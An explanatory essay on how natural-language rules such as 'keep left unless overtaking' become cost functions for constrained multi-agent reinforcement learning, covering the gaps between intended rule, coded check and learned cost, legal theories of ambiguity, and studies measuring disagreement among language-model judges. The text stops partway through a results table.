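# Giving rules in words to groups of AI agents: how ambiguous or context-dependent rules are interpreted, and whether a learned cost captures them

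## What a rule in words must become before agents can learn it

A multi-agent system is a group of programs or robots that act in the same environment, each choosing its own actions. Examples include self-driving cars on a motorway and robots that share a warehouse. The people responsible for such a group want it to do a job within limits, which they usually state in ordinary sentences. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses "Keep left unless overtaking", a rule familiar to British drivers, as an example of a rule that learning agents might have to follow.

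A person who hears that rule fills in many details without noticing, such as how long an overtaking manoeuvre lasts and what to do when roadworks close the left lane. Agents that learn by trial and error don't fill in these details. Training adjusts their behaviour to raise or lower certain numbers, so the rule can influence them only after a programmer or a language model has turned it into a number. Even if the agents learn to keep that number low, it may not match what the person meant.

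### Reward, cost and budget

Reinforcement learning is the standard way to train agents by trial and error. At each time step the environment is in some state, s. On a motorway, the state might list the lane, position and speed of every car. Each agent picks an action, such as braking or changing lane, and these actions together form the joint action, a. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the joint action. In the fully cooperative setting that Wang and colleagues study, all agents receive the same team reward, R(s, a).

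An agent chooses its actions through its policy, a function that assigns a probability to each action available in a given situation. Training changes the policies so as to raise the expected total reward:

J_r(π) = E[ Σ γ^t R(s_t, a_t) ]

Here π stands for the policies of all the agents together, t is the time step, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. An earlier preprint with the same title, by Wang, Fang and colleagues (2024), uses γ = 0.95, so a reward twenty steps away counts for about 36 per cent as much as an immediate one.

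In the driving simulator that Wang and colleagues built for the 2026 version, five learning cars share a road with five others for 50 time steps. A car earns 0.2 per step for not crashing and up to 0.8 more for driving between 20 and 30 metres per second. The reward does not depend on which lane a car is in, so cars trained on it alone have an incentive to stay in the right-hand lane if that lane is faster.

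The usual way to add a limit is the constrained Markov game. It keeps everything above and adds a cost function C(s, a), which charges a number for undesirable states and actions, and a budget d. The agents must now find the policies that maximise J_r(π) subject to

J_c(π) ≤ d

where J_c(π) is the expected discounted total of the costs, defined just as J_r is for rewards. The idea is older than deep learning. *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites Altman and Shwartz (2000) for games of this type in which the agents compete.

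Formulations differ in whether costs apply to the whole team or to each agent. Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026), in *SafeDiSTL*, use a single cost and a single budget for the whole team. In one of their examples, three robots carry one payload, and a crash between the payload and an obstacle is hard to attribute to any one robot. Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, instead give every agent its own cost functions and its own limits. They note that good conduct by each agent may not be enough, as when two cars both decide to cross an unprotected junction, neither aware of the other. "Keep left unless overtaking" seems to be a rule for each car separately, but whether a car can return to the left lane depends on which cars are already there.

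A budget that is too large forbids nothing. If a breach costs 1 per time step and γ is 0.95, a car that breaks the rule at every step forever accumulates a discounted cost of 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, which a budget of 20 or more allows. The rule itself contains no budget, so someone has to decide whether "keep left" means never straying or straying rarely. J_c(π) ≤ d can express "rarely" only as an average, in which many clean journeys offset one terrible one. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) lists alternatives from earlier work, each of which makes a different assumption about what the person wanted, including a limit on the probability that total cost exceeds some level and a separate limit for every state.

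### The Lagrange multiplier as a price

Most training methods enforce the budget by penalizing the agent for the cost it incurs. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated environments for safety research, illustrates this with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer fixes the fine in advance, and the car may learn to accept collisions if trips pay well enough. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer instead sets an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets that rate.

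The fine is the Lagrange multiplier, λ. For a given λ the agents maximise

J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d)

and after each round of training the algorithm adjusts λ. In the form that Zheng and colleagues give, the new λ is the old one plus a small step size times (J_c − d), with a floor at zero. If the agents run up a cost of 8 against a budget of 3 and the step size is 0.01, λ rises by 0.05. If they come in under budget, it falls. Wang and colleagues write the objective more briefly as J_r − λJ_c, which comes to the same thing at any fixed λ because the term λd does not depend on what the agents do.

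Ray and colleagues explain that a designer cannot pick the right λ at the outset because no formula converts a safety requirement into the correct trade-off before training. Too small a penalty produces unsafe behaviour, and too severe a penalty may prevent the agent from learning anything. A person can at least form an opinion about what a budget should be.

Replacing a constraint with a penalty has a further weakness when there are several agents. For a single agent, *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) shows that, under fairly general conditions, solving the penalized problem also solves the constrained one. In *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024) prove that this can fail for a team whose members choose their actions independently. In their example, the duality gap, which is the difference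 between the best values of the two problems, is 3/4.

A smaller case shows how the gap arises. Two cars meet at a junction and each chooses once, without communicating, to go or to wait. The team earns 1 if exactly one car goes and 0 otherwise. Waiting costs a car 1, and each car's expected cost may be at most 0.5. If the cars could share a coin toss, one would go on heads and the other on tails, and the team would earn 1 every time within both limits. Cars that choose independently can earn at most 0.5 on average within the same limits. Now suppose training instead subtracts a penalty λ from the team's reward for each wait. The team then gets 1 − λ if one car goes and the other waits, and 0 if both go. If λ is between 0 and 1, the best independent policies make one car always wait, which exceeds its limit. If λ is above 1, both cars always go. If λ is exactly 1, the two outcomes tie, and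 the penalty does not steer training towards the best permitted behaviour.

The gap may or may not be large enough to matter in real systems. But Chen and colleagues' bound on how far trained policies can exceed their limits includes a term equal to twice the gap, and longer training does not shrink that term. A stable λ therefore does not prove that the agents keep to the budget, and anyone who trains a team this way should measure the final cost directly.

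### From a sentence to a cost function

So far the cost function has been a given, but in practice a programmer has to write it, and Wang and colleagues argue that this makes the method impractical. Writing a cost function takes domain knowledge and a lot of tuning. Traffic rules are worded differently across jurisdictions and change over time, and each version would need its own code. The people who know what limits they want, such as the owner of a household robot, mostly can't write a cost function. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) similarly argues that constraints on what a language model may write are complex and context-dependent, so its method learns them from data.

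The case seems sound to me as far as labour goes.

A rule in words leaves out decisions that code forces a programmer to make, so stating the rule in words may not remove the work of making them. In the driving simulator, for instance, a collision adds 5 to the cost and a breach of a traffic rule adds 1. Somebody decided that one collision is as bad as five breaches, and the rule "keep left unless overtaking" does not include that weighting.

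Wang and colleagues call their formal version of the problem a language-constrained Markov game. At the start of each episode, the environment supplies a sentence l, drawn from a set L, in place of a cost function. A mapping P_c then turns the sentence into a cost function C_l, and the agents must keep the expected discounted total of C_l within the budget d, which the user still sets. In the 2024 preprint, C_l can only be 0 (not violated) or 1 (violated), while the 2026 version allows any non-negative number. Their method, SMALL, uses language models to perform the mapping.

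When costs can take any value instead of only 0 or 1, the number of breaches a budget allows depends on the scale of the cost. If every breach costs 1, an undiscounted budget of 5 allows five breaches. If the learned function assigns a cost of only 0.3 to each breach, the same budget allows sixteen. A user who sets the budget d without knowing this scale does not know how many breaches it allows. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) learns the budget along with the cost function.

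The definition also assumes, as the preprint states, that each sentence l corresponds to a cost function C_l. Because P_c is a mathematical function, it gives each sentence exactly one cost function. Many sentences may share the same one, which is harmless if they are paraphrases.

Ordinary rules easily break this assumption. Suppose a car passes three lorries, with ten-second gaps between them, and stays in the right-hand lane throughout. On one reading of "keep left unless overtaking", the car is overtaking until it has passed the last lorry, so its cost is 0. On another reading, it should have moved back to the left in each gap. At one time step per second and a cost of 1 per step, its cost for the two gaps is 20. Both readings fit the words. Training on the first produces cars that stay out, and training on the second produces cars that weave between lorries, which the person who gave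 the rule might like even less. A rule is ambiguous in this way when its words correspond to several cost functions, and P_c has to pick one. The preprint leaves ambiguous and conflicting constraints to future work.

Context-dependence is a different problem, in which the right cost changes with the situation. C_l can handle this if the state includes the relevant facts, because it takes the state as an input and can assign a cost to the right-hand lane in some states and not in others. A list of current lanes, positions and speeds can leave out such a fact, since it is the same whether a car level with a slower one is halfway past it or has been there for five minutes. A designer can fix this by adding some history to the state. Adding detail does not settle the case of the three lorries, where all the facts are known but the meaning of the sentence is still unclear.

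### Four things to keep apart

In discussions of this subject, the word "constraint" has at least four meanings. The *intended constraint* is what the person who gave the rule wants the agents to avoid, whether or not the words express it fully. The *rule* is the sentence they gave. The *coded cost* is a check that a programmer writes into the simulator and that experimenters treat as the ground truth. The *learned cost* is what a trained model predicts from the text of the rule and a description of the situation. In SMALL, the agents train on this cost, not the coded cost.

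The preprint shows how far a coded check can differ from the rules it stands for. In one of its environments, robots move around a floor marked with blue circles, and 86 sentences tell them to avoid the circles. These include "Ensure no physical interaction with blue circular objects", "Maintain a safe distance from all blue circles at all times", and figurative ones such as "Stay away from the tears of the sky". All 86 share one coded check, under which a robot incurs a cost when its edge comes within one metre of the centre of a blue circle. Unless the circle is nearly two metres across, a robot whose edge is 0.9 metres from the centre has not touched it. That robot has kept the first rule on any natural reading, but it still incurs a cost. A fast robot 1.1 metres away incurs none, though the person who asked for a safe distance may well have wanted more room.

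Researchers in this field usually compare the learned cost, or the behaviour of agents trained on it, with the coded cost. Wang and colleagues use coded checks to count violations when they evaluate their agents, and in the preprint they treat algorithms with access to the coded cost as oracles. But the user wants to know whether the learned cost matches the intended constraint, and comparing it with code shows this only to the extent that the programmer understood the rule as the user did.

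Ray and colleagues discuss an older form of this worry. Critics had objected that mistakes in a cost function also produce unsafe agents, so constrained reinforcement learning only moves the problem of matching an agent's behaviour to its user's intentions. Ray and colleagues reply that people can learn cost functions from human data, as they do reward functions, and conjecture that a learned prohibition such as "do not physically strike a human" would transfer between tasks better than a learned reward. That may be right, but learning such a cost requires data about what people mean. A score against the one-metre check doesn't provide it, because a model that correctly took "no physical interaction" to mean no touching would disagree with the check every time a robot passed close by, and the experiment would count each disagreement as the model's error.

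## Finding the points where a rule can be read in more than one way

Somebody decided, without writing it down, that all 86 sentences about blue circles meant the same thing, so all of them got the same one-metre check. Every rule needs such decisions, and the person who wants the rule can make them before any model processes the sentence. This involves finding the points the sentence leaves open, writing out a few precise readings, and looking for a situation in which those readings give different results.

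Rule 264 of the Highway Code, the official guide for road users in England, Scotland and Wales, is a good test case. It is one of four motorway rules that Wang and colleagues use in their driving simulator. The current text, in the Highway Code's *Motorways (253 to 274)*, begins "Keep in the left lane unless overtaking". Under the rest of the rule, drivers who are overtaking should return to the left lane when it is safe, and drivers in the left lane should move over, if they can do so safely, to give more space to people or stopped vehicles on the hard shoulder, the emergency strip at the edge of the road.

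### Seven tests for a sentence

One way to find ambiguity in a rule's words or grammar is to write two paraphrases that a competent speaker would accept, then look for a situation that breaks only one of them. "Robots must not follow people with trolleys" is ambiguous because either the robots or the people may have the trolleys. Single words can also be ambiguous. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) gives the example "He is in the grip of a vice", which may describe a man with a bad character trait or a man caught in a tool. In Rule 264, "overtaking" is ambiguous, as in the case of the three lorries. Even "the left lane" is ambiguous on stretches where the authorities open the hard shoulder as an extra lane.

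Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026), in *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, distinguish ambiguous words such as "bank", which has unrelated meanings, from underspecified words such as "animal", which covers dogs and many other things. Depending on the kind of word, someone writing a rule has to pick a meaning or decide how much of the range to include.

You can test whether a term is **vague** by starting from a case that clearly follows the rule and changing one quantity in small steps until the case clearly breaks it. The term is vague if nobody can name the step at which the verdict changed. "Keep a safe distance" is vague because 100 metres may be clearly safe and 1 metre clearly unsafe, with no obvious boundary in between. "When it is safe" in Rule 264 is vague in the same way.

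**Exceptions** can leave it unclear when they begin and end, whether they give permission or only lift one prohibition, and whether there are others. Under "No robots in the loading bay unless delivering", it is unclear whether a robot that has just dropped its load is still delivering. A driver who moves out 50 metres behind a lorry is overtaking, but one who moves out 500 metres behind it may not be. Overtaking isn't always permitted. Under Rule 265, a car towing a trailer may not normally use the right-hand lane of a three-lane motorway, even to overtake.

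A car may also need to leave the left lane for reasons other than overtaking. A vehicle may be stopped on the hard shoulder, the left lane may be closed with a red X (Rule 258), or it may lead off the motorway at a junction (Rule 266). A cost function based only on the words "keep left unless overtaking" would penalise a car for responding correctly to any of these.

**History.** A rule depends on history if two different pasts could lead to the same photograph of the scene but opposite verdicts. "Do not visit a shelf twice" is one example, since a photograph of a robot at a shelf can't show whether it has been there before. Rule 268, which Rule 264 refers to, is another. In congested traffic, drivers may pass cars on their right if they are keeping up with their own lane, but they may not move into a lane on their left to overtake. A photograph taken during the pass would look the same in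 both cases.

**Unstated purpose.** One way to find an ambiguity is to work out what the rule is for, then look for a case in which breaking its wording does no harm or following it does some. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller imagined a law against sleeping in railway stations. Police arrest two men. One is a passenger who dozed off sitting upright while waiting for a delayed train at 3 a.m. The other has settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but has not yet fallen asleep. Only the passenger has slept and so broken the law as worded, but the other man is much closer to what it was meant to prevent. The purpose of lane discipline, according to Highways England's *Little changes, change everything*, is to avoid congestion and collisions, and a car alone in the middle lane at night causes little of either.

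**Figurative wording** can be tested by asking several people to restate it literally and checking whether their versions agree. In the robot experiment, "the tears of the sky" meant blue circles, but it could just as well mean rain. Rule 264 contains no figures of speech, but the popular name for breaking it, "lane hogging", is one. Highways England describes it literally as staying in a middle lane "longer than necessary", which is vague.

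A rule can be unclear about whether it applies to each agent separately or to the group as a whole. Reading it with "each agent" and then "the agents together" in front can reveal the ambiguity. With five robots, "carry no more than ten boxes" allows fifty boxes in total under the first reading and ten under the second. In Rule 264, "you" means the individual driver, so the rule fairly clearly applies to each driver.

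These tests also miss the Code's distinction between legal prohibitions and advice. Rule 265 uses a capitalised "MUST NOT" and cites the regulations behind it, while Rule 264 uses "should" and cites none. Wang and colleagues assign a cost of 1 to a breach of either rule. Someone who thinks a legal prohibition matters more than advice would assign a higher cost to breaching Rule 265.

### Three readings of Rule 264

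Suppose two lorries are travelling in the left lane at 25 metres per second, with 200 metres of clear road between them. A car 5 metres long is passing them in the middle lane at 30 metres per second. Its rear bumper is 50 metres ahead of the first lorry. Should it move back to the left lane before it reaches the second?

That depends partly on what counts as safe. Highways England advises drivers to stay at least two seconds behind the vehicle in front. Here, this means the car should stay 60 metres behind the lorry ahead, and the lorry behind should stay 50 metres behind the car. The car is 145 metres behind the lorry ahead and gains 5 metres on it each second, so it could spend 17 seconds in the left lane before coming too close, ignoring the time it needs to change lanes.

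Leaving aside closed lanes, junctions and stopped vehicles, here are three readings precise enough to program:

- *One at a time.* A car outside the left lane breaks the rule whenever it could be in the left lane with a two-second gap ahead and behind.
- *Whole line.* The same applies, except that a car is still overtaking if it will draw level with another slower vehicle within 30 seconds.
- *Obstruction.* A car outside the left lane breaks the rule only if it could return with those gaps and is holding up a faster vehicle.

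The car will reach the second lorry in 29 seconds. At a cost of 1 per second, staying out has a cost of 17 under the one-at-a-time reading and 0 under the whole-line reading. Two further situations distinguish the obstruction reading from the others.

| Situation | One at a time | Whole line | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200-metre gap, nobody behind the car | Breach | No breach | No breach |
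| 200-metre gap, faster car held up behind | Breach | No breach | Breach |
| Empty motorway, car in the middle lane | Breach | Breach | No breach |

The current wording favours the one-at-a-time reading, since it tells drivers to return as soon as they safely can. But an older version, in the Highway Code's *Motorway lane discipline*, tells drivers overtaking "a number of slower-moving vehicles" to return once they are safely past. The Northern Irish government's text, nidirect's *Motorways (253 to 273)*, has almost the same wording. The older wording fits the whole-line reading better, as does Rule 268's ban on weaving in and out of lanes to overtake. The obstruction reading fits the purpose Highways England describes but is hard to get from the wording.

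Confident summaries can hide these differences. Safe Driving for Life's *Why hogging the middle lane of motorways is dangerous* describes the Code as "very clear" and concludes that the middle and right lanes are for overtaking only. Under Rule 264, however, drivers should also leave the left lane to make room for people on the hard shoulder.

The choice of safe gap also affects whether the ambiguity matters. With a three-second gap, the car could spend only 6 seconds in the left lane. With a four-second gap, it would need 225 metres between the lorries and couldn't return at all, so the one-at-a-time and whole-line readings would agree. It therefore makes sense to settle the vague terms provisionally first, since that may remove some of the disagreements about the ambiguous ones.

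### Why better drafting cannot close every gap

People leave some parts of a rule unstated because they rely on their listeners to supply them. Grice, a philosopher of language, distinguishes what someone says from what they imply. In his example, one person asks another how a friend is getting on in his job at a bank. The other replies that the friend likes his colleagues and "hasn't been to prison yet". The reply suggests that the friend might be tempted to steal, though the speaker hasn't said so.

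Grice explains such inferences with the Cooperative Principle, which says that people in a conversation expect each other to contribute what the conversation's purpose requires. They expect one another to give enough information and to be truthful, relevant and clear. When a remark seems to fall short, listeners look for an interpretation that makes it cooperative. Grice framed these expectations around exchanging information but noted that the scheme should also cover directing other people's actions, as rules do.

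Read literally, "keep left unless overtaking" applies only to drivers who are not overtaking. Listeners infer that drivers who are overtaking may leave the left lane, because otherwise there would be no point in mentioning them. One can check whether this permission is stated or only implied by trying to cancel it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, speakers can withdraw an implication by adding that they do not mean it. "Keep left unless overtaking, but don't take this as permission to overtake" is consistent, so the permission is only implied. Rule 267 restricts the permission in this way by requiring drivers to be sure that overtaking is safe and legal before they do it.

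A careful drafter can write down many implied conditions once someone has noticed them, but the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that some gaps would remain. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he considers a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Cars, buses and motorcycles are clearly vehicles, but it is unclear whether a child's electric toy car counts as one.

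Hart gives two reasons why the people who made the rule may not have settled whether it covers toy cars. First, they could not foresee every combination of facts that would arise. Second, because they never considered toy cars, they never decided how much quiet they would give up for the children's enjoyment, so their aim is indeterminate until the case comes up and somebody chooses between the two.

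This is a serious problem for a learned cost, which is supposed to match what the person meant, because in a case like this the person did not mean anything definite. More data about their past intentions cannot supply the answer, so someone has to ask them to decide the new case. Their answer will then be a decision about what they want now rather than a report of what they wanted before.

Hart called this feature of general words their open texture. The term comes from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann. Zeifert's *Rethinking Hart* quotes him as arguing that nobody can foresee every circumstance in which a statement would be true or false. Open texture differs from ordinary vagueness. A vague phrase like "safe distance" already has borderline cases, whereas a word like "lorry" may cause no trouble for years, until somebody builds a machine that only partly resembles one.

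Adding guidance on how to interpret the rule helps, but Hart points out that this guidance also uses general words that need interpreting. Examples need interpreting too. He describes a father who takes off his hat in church and tells his son to watch how to behave. The boy still has to work out whether it matters which hand he uses or where he puts the hat. A model that learns a rule from labelled examples similarly has to work out which details matter.

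Hart argued that general words have a core of settled meaning, surrounded by what he called a penumbra of debatable cases. Fuller thought Hart had conceded too little, and gave the example of residents who want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle in the ordinary sense, but the ban on vehicles may not be meant to exclude it. According to *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008), Fuller insisted that a rule's language could never determine an outcome by itself.

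Hart's view implies that a model can apply a rule's words alone in ordinary cases and needs its purpose only at the margins, while Fuller's implies that it always needs the purpose. Lane discipline gives Fuller some support, because a car in the left lane beside a broken-down vehicle is an ordinary case of keeping left, yet under the Code it should move over. However, the drafters dealt with that case by adding a sentence. In practice, the person giving the rule can state its purpose with little effort, without first settling the philosophical dispute.

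### Precise rules and broad standards

A programmer can make any term precise by choosing a threshold, but this decides future cases before anyone knows what they look like, a danger Hart discusses as formalism. A one-metre limit is easy to apply but stays the same at every speed. A standard such as "take reasonable care" can allow for speed, but somebody then has to judge each case.

Hart thought that precise rules work best where few circumstances would change the verdict. His main example is killing, but he also mentions the rule about which side of the road to drive on, where the choice of side hardly matters as long as everyone makes the same one. The argument also applies to groups of agents, which need to predict one another's movements. If some cars return to the left lane in every gap and others stay out, it is harder for each kind to anticipate the other.

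Standards work better where circumstances vary too much to list the right responses in advance. For instance, legislators can ask an industry to provide "safe systems" of work and leave a specialist body to write detailed rules after investigating that industry. Under a standard of "reasonable care", individuals first judge for themselves what the standard requires, and a court may correct them later. In both arrangements, someone is responsible for making the standard more definite.

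Rule writers can also have good reasons to leave a term open. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) notes that lawmakers who favour different meanings may be able to agree on a text that permits both. An open term also lets them adapt to circumstances they could not predict. But it makes the law harder to interpret and enforce, a problem that legal systems limit through appeals, precedents and agencies that clarify the law. He and colleagues argue that open terms are riskier in AI training because current methods for training on written principles lack comparable safeguards. They also found that AI models often disagreed about whether a response complied with a principle.

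That argument applies with some force to a learned cost. A court hears disputes one at a time, and the losing side can object. A model that predicts costs may score thousands of situations before a person looks at any of them, and by then the agents have already adapted to its predictions. Leaving "when it is safe" open makes sense if someone will review difficult cases and feed the decisions back into training. Otherwise, the model's predictions will determine what the phrase means in practice, without anyone having chosen that meaning.

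### Whether people disagree and models notice

There is little direct evidence of how far people disagree about Rule 264. GB News' *Motorists ignore major Highway Code rule as thousands face £100 fine* reports a survey of 2,000 adults by the dashcam seller Nextbase. In it, 17 per cent said they automatically moved into the middle lane even when the road was clear, and 10 per cent said they went straight to the outside lane. Yet 86 per cent of motorway users believed they followed the lane rules correctly.

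The questions asked about habits and self-assessment, so these figures do not establish much disagreement about the rule's meaning. If the percentages refer to the same group of people, as few as 3 per cent may both drift into the middle lane and believe they follow the rules. Some of those drivers may hold something like the obstruction reading, while others may not know the rule. A better test would describe the 200-metre gap to many drivers and ask each whether the car should return.

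People agree much more on whether a simple sentence is ambiguous. In *Trick or Neat*, Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues (2025) had three annotators independently label a random half of 1,529 English sentences. The annotators' agreement, corrected for chance, was 91 per cent. However, the sentences are variations on 40 textbook-style examples, which are tidier than real rules.

Language models do worse on such sentences. An early test was AmbiEnt, a dataset Liu and colleagues published in 2023 to examine how ambiguity affects whether one sentence follows from another. According to Regneri and colleagues, Liu's team concluded that language models did not handle ambiguity properly.

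Karamolegkou and colleagues later asked four models with about 7 billion parameters each whether sentences were ambiguous. "The man saw the woman with the telescope" is ambiguous, but "The man saw the woman with the book" is not, because people don't use books to see. On grammatical ambiguities of this kind, the models' average accuracy ranged from 36 to 53 per cent. Gemma scored highest, answering "yes" to almost everything. On AmbiEnt, the models scored between 30 and 70 per cent.

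The same experiment suggests that the models contain information about ambiguity that their answers do not reflect. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal activations often identified ambiguous sentences with at least 90 per cent accuracy. But the researchers used only 142 variations of the telescope sentence to test this, so the classifier may have learned something specific to that sentence.

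In *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mo, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with 5,712 Chinese sentences and twelve models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. When the models had to answer "yes" or "no" immediately, their accuracy ranged from 43 to 63 per cent, and ten of the twelve scored below the 58 per cent they would have got by always answering "no". Asking the models to reason step by step helped in most cases, but the largest Qwen model still sometimes missed the ambiguity in its reasoning, attributed it to the wrong cause or settled on one meaning too soon.

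They also had models translate the sentences into English several times. The translations varied more in meaning when the original was ambiguous, although those from models trained to follow instructions varied less, and these models were overconfident. Someone checking a rule could similarly ask a model for several independent paraphrases. Differences between them would be worth investigating, but agreement would not show that the rule is clear, since models tend to favour the most common meaning.

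People and models also appeared to differ in a Turkish experiment, *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning* (2026), which varied how plausible each meaning of an ambiguous sentence was. People reliably shifted towards the more plausible meaning, while models shifted less and inconsistently. People and models were measured differently, so only their preferred meanings can be compared. The result is still a reason for caution, because rules like "keep left unless overtaking" rely on the reader to rule out silly interpretations.

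Models may also process ambiguous words differently from general ones. Regneri and colleagues trained small models on recipes and children's stories in which invented words replaced pairs of ordinary ones. The models used context to distinguish the meanings when an invented word stood for two unrelated things, such as marmalade and a structure, but their internal representation stayed general when it stood for two similar things, such as mango and papaya. If larger models behave likewise, they may pick one meaning for an ambiguous word in a rule without saying so, while leaving a general word such as "vehicle" unresolved.

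Most of these tests only require a model to judge whether a sentence is ambiguous. *Uncovering the Fragility of Trustworthy LLMs through Chinese Textual Ambiguity* (2025) also has models write out all the plausible meanings, which is harder and closer to what someone preparing a rule needs. The results also come from fairly small models, and the strongest models of 2026 may do considerably better. But projects that train agents often use small models to keep costs down. Wang and colleagues, for example, check for violations with Qwen3-0.6B, which has about 0.6 billion parameters, fewer than any model that Mo and colleagues tested.

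## Measuring disagreement between readers and rewriting the rule

Language models often fail to recognise an ambiguous sentence when asked about it directly. Another test, which works even if nobody notices the ambiguity, is to give several people or models the same rule and cases and ask each one which cases break the rule. If they disagree about a case, either the rule leaves something open there or some of them have misapplied it.

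### Disagreement entropy

He and colleagues measure the split with Shannon entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. If a share p of the readers find a breach, the disagreement entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The entropy of the readers' votes is 0 when they all agree and 1 bit when the vote is tied. With five readers, a vote of 3 to 2 gives 0.6 × 0.737 + 0.4 × 1.322, or 0.97 bits, and a vote of 4 to 1 gives 0.8 × 0.322 + 0.2 × 2.322, or 0.72 bits. The average entropy over many cases is a score for the whole rule.

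Suppose three readers judge the motorway cases under Rule 264, and each holds one of the three readings set out earlier. For the car in the 200-metre gap with nobody behind it, only the one-at-a-time reader finds a breach, so the entropy is 0.92 bits. For the car alone in the middle lane of an empty motorway, the entropy is again 0.92 bits, but the obstruction reader is the one who disagrees. Because different disputes can get the same score, it is worth keeping the individual votes and asking readers for their reasons.

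A small panel can also miss a disagreement. If 90 per cent of all possible readers would find a breach, five readers picked at random will all agree 59 per cent of the time.

### Five models and 56 rules

He and colleagues applied this measure to the constitution that Anthropic published for its AI model Claude. A constitution is a list of written principles that a model uses to criticise and compare replies during training. The researchers adapted 56 of the principles into rules and drew 5,000 test conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges between people and chatbots. Five open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters judged whether the chatbot's reply complied with a rule, each answering "yes" or "no". They applied all 56 rules to 1,000 of the conversations, then the five most disputed rules to all 5,000.

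For 20 of the rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, Rule 3 and Rule 47, this happened in more than 85 per cent. Rule 3 requires a reply to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", among other things, and Rule 47 requires it to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit". Rule 3 had an average entropy of 0.81, close to the 0.97 that a panel of five would reach if it split 3 to 2 every time.

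These figures probably overstate how ambiguous the original principles are. Anthropic's version asks a model to choose the better of two replies, whereas the adapted version sets a requirement for every reply. A good answer to a question about a spreadsheet formula, for example, won't mention equality. Two such answers would tie on the equality principle in Anthropic's version, but in the adapted version each judge has to decide whether saying nothing about equality breaks the rule. The prompt didn't let judges answer that the rule didn't apply. Anyone repeating the test should add that option and count those answers separately.

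There is some evidence that disagreement between models reflects real difficulty. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared how models and people sorted texts into categories, and found that the models disagreed with one another much more on the texts that had divided the people. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) argues for using models from different vendors, because models from the same family share biases and may agree for that reason alone. The panel used by He and colleagues had two Qwen models, two Gemma models and one Llama model, so it may amount to fewer than five independent readers.

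The researchers also tested how the judges interpret a rule by default. Each judge assessed the same replies first without guidance, then with an instruction to follow the ordinary meaning of the words (a "narrow" reading), and finally with an instruction to serve the rule's purpose (a "broad" reading). Where the two instructions led to opposite verdicts, the researchers checked which verdict matched the unguided one. All five models leaned towards broad readings on average, though most leaned narrow on a few rules, such as one against offending non-western cultural traditions.

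A reader who interprets "keep left unless overtaking" broadly might excuse a car alone in the middle lane because it obstructs nobody. Someone who wants the rule applied literally should therefore tell the model so.

### Naming an interpretive strategy

The first of He and colleagues' two remedies is to tell the readers how to interpret the rule. The wording of the rule stays the same, and the prompt adds one of 12 interpretive strategies. Two are the narrow and broad instructions, and the other ten come from the canons of construction, guidelines that American judges use to interpret statutes.

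The strategies can lead to different interpretations of the same rule. A reader using "negative implication" treats any list in a rule as complete. "Keep left unless overtaking" lists one exception, so on this reading a car that moves out to give a stopped vehicle more room breaks the rule. A reader using "omitted case" doesn't apply a rule to situations it doesn't address, and could conclude that this one doesn't cover stopped vehicles.

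The researchers tried each strategy on the five rules that had divided the panel most. Disagreement was usually highest, or close to it, when the prompt named no strategy. On a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, average entropy fell from 0.59 without a strategy to 0.40 with the broad strategy. For Rule 47, the best strategy was to give every word some effect, which lowered entropy from 0.76 to 0.57. On a rule about preferring human control, the "omitted case" strategy raised entropy slightly, from 0.64 to 0.67. No strategy worked best for every rule, and even the best ones left much disagreement.

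Producing the lowest entropy is not enough reason to choose a strategy, because a narrow and a broad reading may both get unanimous votes while giving opposite verdicts. Only the person who gave the rule can say which verdict they wanted, so the strategies are more useful for finding cases to ask that person about. In a separate analysis with one model, the three or four most divisive strategies accounted for most of the disagreement, and narrow, broad and negative implication were often among them. A quick first check could use just those three.

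### Rewriting the rule automatically

The second remedy changes the wording. For this experiment, He and colleagues had one judge model, Qwen2.5-32B, apply the 12 strategies in turn to simulate 12 readers. They chose the five rules on which its verdicts varied most and compared two ways of rewriting them.

In the prompting method, a smaller model receives the rule and three conversations that caused high disagreement, then writes ten possible revisions. The judge applies each one to a set of development cases under all 12 strategies, and the revision with the lowest average entropy goes into the next round. The process stops after ten rounds, or earlier if a round lowers entropy by less than 0.01.

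The other method uses reinforcement learning to train the smaller model to write better revisions. The reward for each revision is

0.8 × (1 − average entropy) + 0.2 × (1 − edit distance)

Edit distance measures how many characters have changed, on a scale from 0 to 1, and is meant to keep the revision close to the original. It does this only weakly, because an unchanged rule with an entropy of 0.9 scores 0.28, while a completely different sentence that everyone applies the same way scores 0.8. Edit distance also measures changes in meaning poorly, since inserting "not" can reverse a rule but changes only a few characters.

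The researchers tested the revisions on the 5,000 conversations they had set aside. These are the ones they selected for low entropy and acceptable meaning, all of which came from a model trained on the five rules together:

| Rule | Original wording | Revised wording | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | "discourage and oppose" torture and other cruelty | "not promote or condone" it | 0.265 | 0.027 |
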